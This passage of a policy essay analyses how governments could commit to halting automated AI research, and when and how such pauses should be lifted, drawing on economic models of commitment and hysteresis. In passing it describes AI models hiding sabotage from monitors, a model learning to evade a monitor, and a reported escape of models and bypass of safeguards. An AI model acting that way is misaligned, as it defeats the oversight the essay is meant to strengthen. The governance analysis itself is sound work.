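The argument is weaker if companies would behave the same way whatever they expected the government to do. Suppose the company would lose 50 instead of 10 by keeping its reviewers, because a rival would overtake it. It would then remove them even if it were sure of a halt, and the rule would force the government to impose a halt that does more harm than good. A rule that covers every competitor avoids much of this problem, because no company falls behind by complying.

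Governments may also need to commit to restraint. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone copy it, but people who expected that would invent less. Similarly, a government that wants honest reports about AI research will be tempted to punish a company for whatever a report reveals, but a company that expects punishment will measure less. Congress could rule out fines for problems that a company reports itself, while still allowing officials to halt dangerous work.

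### An override at a known price

A completely rigid rule would apply even when a halt would be a disaster. Monetary economists faced the same problem with inflation. One solution was for a government to appoint a central banker who disliked inflation more than it did, but whom it could still dismiss. Because dismissal would do the government some harm, the banker can be strict in ordinary times. The banker has to give way in an extreme crisis, when the government would accept that harm.

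For AI, a law could impose a halt automatically but let the President waive it by accepting a political burden, such as having to defend the waiver before Congress. Suppose that burden is 20 in the units above. In the ordinary case, the benefit of a waiver would be only 10, so the halt goes ahead. If hospitals depended on the system and a halt would cause a loss of 120, the benefit of a waiver would be 70 and the President would grant it. The burden has to be between 10 and 70 to produce both results.

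A company could sell its system to hospitals and the army to push the cost of a halt above 70, and then be fairly confident of a waiver. If every company expected waivers and removed its reviewers, the government would have to halt the whole industry at once, which might cost far more than Congress assumed when it set the price. Similarly, in exchange-rate policy, a promise to hold a currency's value except in a crisis can work worse than a promise with no exceptions if people doubt the government will keep it.

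### Ways to commit in advance

Policymakers lose more by breaking a strong commitment than a weak one. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that this is a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments, so governments will probably prefer the weaker of the following methods.

Congress could write the consequence into a statute, so that it applies without an official's decision. A 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal comes close. It would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP unless they gave the government any material it requested for testing, such as code and model weights, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which a company earning $20 billion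 a year might decide to pay. Congress could also repeal the rule, and prosecutors could decline to enforce it.

An independent agency could make the decision instead of politicians who worry about the next election. It would lose that independence if the President could remove its head, as the White House did with CAISI's director in April, or if Congress cut its budget. The July FRONTIER Act would give the decision to a cabinet member, the Commerce Secretary, who under the House text would have to consult an under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observed that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

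A published response plan is quick to produce and tells companies what to expect. Officials who ignore it face little more than embarrassment, and a new president can discard it, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. Vague wording weakens the plan further, because officials can claim they followed it whatever they did.

Contracts and licences could include conditions too. For example, a federal contract could require a company to admit evaluators within a week if AI starts designing most of the company's experiments, and a court could enforce that clause. But a company that does not need the business could refuse the terms, and the government would hurt itself by cancelling a contract for a system its own agencies use.

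The government could make a halt less disruptive by setting aside money in advance for backup systems that customers can switch to. If this reduced the cost of a halt in the example from 60 to 45, a halt would cost less than doing nothing, so the company would have reason to expect one even without a rule. Congress could still take the money back, and the backup would fail if it relied on another company under the same order.

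Promises to other states give them a reason to object if officials do nothing. If the United States had told its allies and China that it would halt unsupervised research above a certain level, it could lose their cooperation by failing to do so. The promise would lose its force if other governments could not check what American companies were doing, or if one of those governments cheated first. A later administration could also withdraw the promise.

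Voluntary agreements are weaker than most of these. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

### How automatic the current plans are

In a bill, "shall" usually requires an official to act and "may" lets the official choose. The table lists measures roughly from most automatic to most discretionary.

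| Measure | Deciding words or rule | What follows without another decision |
|---|---|---|
| CAIP's model bill | Training stops at a score of 80% on a listed benchmark | A halt |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | No person "may deploy" a covered model without complying | No release by a company that withholds material |
| MONITOR Act | Approval has to come before release | No release until approval |
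| OpenAI's Critical level | Company policy calls for a halt | A halt, unless OpenAI's leaders loosen the policy |
| FRONTIER Act: warnings | An evaluator "shall refer" an imminent risk | The Commerce Secretary hears within 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers have to maintain a shutdown capability, but Homeland Security decides on its use | A working switch |
| FRONTIER Act: halts | The Secretary "may issue" an order | Nothing |
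| SAFE AI Act | CAISI could limit capability growth | No limit until CAISI sets one |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce could ask a court for a halt | Nothing |
| White House controls | No published rule | Nothing |

The Kill Switch Act also requires developers to be able to slow or suspend a system, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

Only OpenAI's policy ties a halt to the speed of AI research, and the company can change that policy. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers automated AI development in its testing programme. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the results would be used to write a plan that "shall" recommend standards and licensing requirements, but Congress could ignore those recommendations.

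The July FRONTIER Act would constrain the Secretary more in lifting orders than in issuing them. The Secretary "shall rescind" an order once the company meets the stated criteria, and would have 14 days to answer a company's request to do so. The Secretary would have no deadline for answering an evaluator who warns of an imminent catastrophe. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but would not have to report a decision against issuing one. An official who wanted to avoid a difficult choice could therefore leave an evaluator's warning unanswered.

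Bullock found a related gap in the Great American AI Act. An auditor could conclude that a company's safeguards were inadequate, but the company might not have to do anything meaningful about it.

### The case for judgement

Fixed triggers can become outdated quickly. If CAIP's list of benchmarks had not changed since 2024, its 80% rule would by now probably stop most training runs at the leading companies. Other fixed triggers could become too lenient. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if more efficient training methods allowed dangerous models to be trained with less compute.

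Companies can also plan around a known trigger. If evaluators arrive when the pace of progress doubles, a company can hold back a result and report that progress is 1.9 times as fast. The AI Futures Project suggests including private benchmarks in the government's measurements, which would make them harder to game. An official with some discretion could also investigate a company that repeatedly stayed just below the trigger.

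The first real case will probably differ from the one lawmakers imagined. A trigger based on the pace of research would have missed the two events that most alarmed Washington in the summer of 2026: the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards and the escape of OpenAI's models.

Discretion also keeps options open, because a government can adopt a rule later, when it knows more. Representative Sara Jacobs makes a similar argument for the SAFE AI Act, which a statement from her office quotes her as calling "built to adapt as the technology changes". But companies are deciding now how much human review to keep, and a rule adopted after they have reorganised their research would come too late to influence those decisions.

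The value of discretion also depends on who has it. ARI wants a clear procedure for restricting models, with consequences that do not depend on "political whims". The AI Futures Project warns that its proposed limit on each company's risk relies on subjective judgement, which would make it more vulnerable than simpler rules to a malicious or incompetent government. Bullock objects that the officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June gave the company no due process.

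### Designs in between

The AI Futures Project would start with simple rules and add judgement as the government becomes more capable. One rule would make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, which would discourage them from using that compute to make models more capable. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. Officials would adjust the percentages as they measured AI's capabilities. Another rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

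These rules are easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, but they would restrict companies severely, and someone would still have to decide when to impose them. Milder measures are better suited to an automatic trigger. For example, a law could send resident evaluators to any company that cannot rule out a doubling in its rate of progress. A false alarm would do little harm, and the company could not delay their arrival by arguing over the exact figure. The government would still need enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about mandatory testing before release, which would bind companies only as far as CAISI could carry out the tests.

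Automatic evaluators would also make the threat of a halt more effective. If their presence lowers the example company's payoff by 5, the company will keep its reviewers if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 12.5%, rather than 25%. But officials might treat the evaluators as a sufficient response and never consider anything stronger.

A deadline would make it harder for officials to put off a response. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses bank regulation as one of its examples of the commitment problem, and banking has a precedent for such a deadline. Under a 1991 US law, once a bank's capital falls to a critical level, regulators have 90 days to put it into receivership or a similar arrangement, or document why another course would be better. Bank capital is much easier to measure than the effect of AI on research, so a deadline for AI would probably have to be triggered by an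 evaluator's warning instead of a number.

Suppose the Commerce Secretary had 14 days after such a warning to issue a stop order or give Congress written reasons for not doing so. A company working at triple speed would make six weeks of ordinary progress in that time, so the deadline could not be much longer. The Secretary might write only that the evidence was uncertain, which will nearly always be true. Congress could also ask the Secretary to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and say what evidence would justify an order. It could at least check those answers against later events.

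The Secretary might also miss the deadline. A lawsuit to force a decision could take months, so the law should specify what happens if the Secretary doesn't decide in time, as the Kill Switch Act does for companies' appeals. For AI research, a missed deadline could trigger a temporary ban on using the new model to develop its successor, while customers kept their access.

A mandatory pause on the whole industry is too costly to trigger just because someone missed a deadline. The President should have to make that decision personally, but Congress could make inaction harder by setting a date for the decision and requiring the President to explain a refusal.

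## How controls would be lifted

A pause on automated AI research is supposed to slow AI progress, so slower progress during a pause does not show that the danger has passed. If a company's progress falls from three times its old pace back to the old pace, officials learn that the company is obeying the order, but not what would happen if the research resumed.

If a few months of a pause pass without incident, either the danger has gone or the pause is working, and it is hard to tell which. The company will prefer the first explanation. A government therefore needs evidence that the pause itself could not have produced before it lifts the pause.

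### What could justify lifting a pause

Controls might be lifted if safeguards improve, officials learn more about the acceleration, or society becomes better able to withstand a dangerous model. The criteria below are examples.

| Exit criterion | Who could confirm it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testers hide 300 sabotaged experiments in the work of AI agents, and the company's monitors catch them all | Resident evaluators | A better model might hide sabotage more skilfully than the testers |
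| A government team tries for a month to steal the model's weights and fails | An intelligence agency | A foreign state might have more time, or help from an employee |
| New analysis of data from before the pause traces the acceleration to extra chips | A CAISI team with no ties to the company | The company's records might be incomplete |
| In a small trial, each round of AI-run research yields less than the one before | Evaluators on a secure cluster | Results might differ at full scale |
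| The halted model fails to break into copies of hospital and power-grid systems | The agency that protects critical infrastructure | Real systems might be weaker than the copies |
| Every covered company has resident evaluators and an agreed measure of automation | Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office | Evaluators might be present but lack the skills |

As with 300 spot checks at a data centre, a perfect score on the first test would be good evidence that the monitors miss less than 1% of sabotage.

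Analyzing old data has a particular advantage, because a pause cannot distort records made before it began. For example, a few more months of work on the data behind METR's estimates for Anthropic might narrow the wide range of those estimates and show whether the alarm was false.

The small trial would test whether gains compound. Suppose the first round of AI-run research raises a model's score by 20 points, the second by 12 and the third by about 7. Each gain is three-fifths of the one before, and if that pattern held, the total could never exceed

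$$\frac{20}{1-0.6} = 50$$

points. Gains of 20, 24 and 29 points would be a strong reason to keep the pause. The trial would itself involve some of the research that the government had halted, so it should be small and isolated. Three rounds are also not much to extrapolate from.

The last criterion would allow a milder response to replace a stricter one. A government that paused research because it had no evaluators could ease the pause once it had them. The July FRONTIER Act, in the text from Rep. Trahan's office, would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed evaluation firms.

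Scher and colleagues suggest much more demanding conditions for ending their proposed global halt. These could include a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

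Those conditions suit a danger as large as MIRI's researchers expect, but governments could argue for years about whether experts had reached a consensus. Researchers might also struggle to show that their methods would work on more capable models if they cannot train those models.

Officials should write the criteria for lifting a pause when they impose it. If they wait, the company and its critics will each argue for the tests whose results already support their side.

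### Why the threshold for lifting should often be lower

Officials could simply lift a pause as soon as the probability of danger fell below the level that justified starting it. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed why that can be a mistake when changing course is expensive. Dixit's model has a firm that pays $k$ to enter a market and $\ell$ to leave it, with running costs of $w$ and an interest rate of $\rho$. The price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm should enter at a price $P_{\text{in}}$ and leave at a price $P_{\text{out}}$, where

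$$P_{\text{in}} > w + \rho k \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{out}} < w - \rho \ell$$

Between those two prices, the firm keeps doing what it was already doing. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found a significant gap between the prices even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

For a government considering a pause, the probability of danger plays the role of the price. In the earlier expected-loss model, a pause was worth starting at a probability of about 14%, because it cost 55 more than evaluators alone and prevented another 400 of loss if the danger was real. Suppose 31 of that 55 goes to starting the pause, such as bringing in inspectors and moving customers to other services. Once the government has spent the 31, lifting the pause saves only the remaining 24, so the pause is worth keeping until the probability falls below 24/400, or 6%.

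Applying Dixit's result would lower the lifting point further, because a government that lifts a pause and changes its mind has to bear the burden of starting it again. It would also raise the starting point above 14%, but that part of the result fits AI badly because a firm that waits loses some profit, whereas a government that waits could lose its chance to prevent a disaster.

Noisy evidence makes the second threshold more useful. Suppose evaluators revise their estimate of the danger every month:

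| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (%) | 9 | 15 | 12 | 16 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Single threshold of 14% | – | pause | – | pause | – | pause | – | pause | – | – | – | – |
| Start at 14%, lift at 6% | – | pause | pause | pause | pause | pause | pause | pause | pause | pause | pause | – |

With a single threshold, the government starts and lifts four pauses, and research stops for four months in all. A company could save its riskiest experiments for the months between pauses. With two thresholds, there is one pause of ten months. This means six more months of lost research than with a single threshold but six fewer changes of course, so it does less harm whenever one change does more harm than a month of pause. It also gives more protection if the danger is real.

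The threshold for lifting controls does not always have to be lower than the threshold for imposing them. In *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, Weeds (1999) found that firms whose research has unpredictable results may abandon a project sooner than the usual break-even rule suggests, sometimes while they still expect a profit. A government should likewise use a narrower gap between the two thresholds if it can restart a pause easily, or if a long pause is driving research into secret laboratories.

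### Preventing permanent emergencies

A low threshold for lifting a pause also suits officials who like having the power. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in modern constitutions, which have rules for how an emergency begins but inadequate rules for how it ends. Governments can then keep renewing emergency powers indefinitely.

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) gives examples of how long emergency powers can last. As of 2004, Israel had been in an official state of emergency since its creation, and its parliament could renew it by a simple majority. French President Charles de Gaulle took emergency powers against an attempted military revolt in Algeria in 1961 and kept them for months after the revolt failed. Ancient Rome was stricter: a dictator could serve at most six months and could not renew the term. About ninety dictators held office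 over three centuries, and none broke that rule.

An expiry date does little to end a control if renewal is easy. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could renew 90-day orders any number of times by making a new finding each time, without a vote in Congress. For presidential emergencies in general, the Cato Institute recommends that they expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress then vote on each one-year renewal.

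Ackerman would make renewal harder over time. In a full US Senate, the proposal would work like this:

| Stage of the emergency | What it takes to continue | Senators needed |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or up to two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | The executive's decision | None |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 |
| Next two months | 70% | 70 |
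| After that | 80% | 80 |

Each vote would force a public debate about whether the state of emergency was still necessary. A President who knew that each renewal needed more support than the last would use the powers more cautiously. Legislators who had voted for the first renewals could oppose a later one without looking weak.

Under such a rule, 21 senators could end a pause on AI research after six or seven months, even if the evidence of danger had grown. AI companies would need to persuade only those 21. Ackerman designed the rule for terrorism. He argued that terrorism does not threaten the existence of a country like the United States, and that a government that stays too powerful for too long is the greater risk. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction would reject that premise in the case of AI.

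Congress could keep much of the benefit if a failed vote replaced the pause with resident evaluators and a cap on AI-run experiments, instead of ending all controls. The minority could then end the pause, which is the most severe measure, but the evaluators would still keep the government informed.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could also challenge each renewal in court, and the court would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force during the challenge unless the court decided otherwise. Judges would probably defer to the Secretary on whether a model was still dangerous, but they could catch a renewal that lacked reasons or relied on old facts.

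### Easing a pause in stages

Officials could avoid a single decision about the whole pause by reopening one activity at a time. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, because the Secretary could lift part of an order or make a restriction depend on whether a company had particular safeguards. A pause on automated research might end in this order:

1. AI-run safety experiments resume.
2. AI-run capability experiments resume, but a person has to approve each one.
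3. The company can use half as much compute for unsupervised experiments as it did before the pause.
4. The remaining limit on compute ends, and large training runs resume.

Easing controls in stages would also give officials evidence they can't get during a full pause. If AI-run experiments return to half their old level and the pace of progress triples again, officials can stop easing the controls. Each stage has to last long enough for evaluators to measure the pace of progress, which could take several months if they need as long as METR did.

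A government could also reopen company by company, as each one passes the tests. That would reward good safeguards but give the first company a lead and encourage the others to rush their tests. Reopening for everyone on the same date avoids these problems but makes the most careful company wait for the slowest. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies resume only the first two stages before that date, once they pass.

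### When controls end too soon

The pressures against a pause grow while it lasts, even if the danger stays the same, because each month without a disaster makes the original warning look exaggerated. Officials will also hear that China is catching up. The AI Futures Project points out that an American pause would slow Chinese companies too, because the US models they could copy and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. How much this helps depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

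Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to lift an order once the company met the criteria stated in the order, even if those criteria turned out to be too weak and the danger remained. For example, if an order required a company to install a monitor and the model then learned to evade it, the company could still demand release from the order. The Secretary might be able to issue a new order by treating the evasion as a new fact.

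If the Secretary let a 90-day order lapse before renewing it, restoring the halt would require a new provisional order, which must be based on materially different facts from the previous one. A Secretary who was a day late might therefore be unable to restore the halt on the same evidence. Congress could fix this by allowing a short grace period.

MIRI's draft treaty is designed to resist pressure of this kind. It has no expiry date, and its executive council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve any amendment unanimously. The council would review the treaty every three years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but could still be too short, so they would prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early.

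A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Even that requirement might not restrain a determined government. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions, and in 2019 the United States left a missile treaty with no end date, citing Russian violations. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Each country would then have to trust the other not to use its switch without good reason.

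### The surge after a pause

A pause can store up progress for later. Suppose a government halts large training runs for 18 months, but companies double their hardware every year and keep improving their methods. If those methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the first model after the pause could have

$$(2 \times 3)^{1.5} \approx 15$$

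times the effective compute of the last one before it. Without the halt, companies might have made the same gain over several models and learned from each. If the pause had also stopped research on methods, the jump would have been only about 2.8 times, from hardware alone. Pausing research as well as training therefore makes the eventual restart less abrupt.

The government could also limit how much effective compute increases from one model to the next after the pause. If each model could have at most three times the effective compute of the last one evaluators had tested, companies would need three models to use up the gain built up during the pause, with a round of tests after each. Officials would have to measure improvements in methods as well as chips, or the limit would not cover the largest part of the gain.

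Whether a surge is dangerous depends on where the risk comes from. Gan's finding that a company returning with more compute can be safer makes sense if each month with a dangerous model in use adds to the risk. But a surge would be worse than steady progress if the main risk is that a new model differs too much from the ones researchers understand.

### What the plans and bills provide

| Plan or measure | How a control would end |
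|---|---|
| Gladstone action plan | None of its four steps eases a control |
| CAIP's model bill | An emergency ends within a year unless Congress extends it |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's national project | The technical team makes an evidence-based case that training is safe |
| OpenAI's Critical level | The company specifies safeguards that it considers adequate |
| White House holds of June 2026 | A new safeguard and promises from Anthropic; no published criteria for OpenAI |
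| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The company meets the stated criteria, the imminent risk passes or the order expires |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No expiry date and no conditions for lifting an order |
| Anthropic's draft | No time limit reported |
| MONITOR Act | The government approves the model |
| Amodei's waiting period | It ends after 60 to 90 days |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The council agrees to end it |

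The FRONTIER Act has the most complete rules for lifting controls, but they apply only to one company's model and an imminent catastrophe. Amodei's waiting period has the simplest rule, because it ends on schedule and nobody has to prove that the danger has passed. It would therefore end even if tests had found a serious problem, unless officials had a separate power to extend it.

Of these measures, only OpenAI's policy sets a condition for ending a halt that the speed of AI research could trigger, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met that condition.
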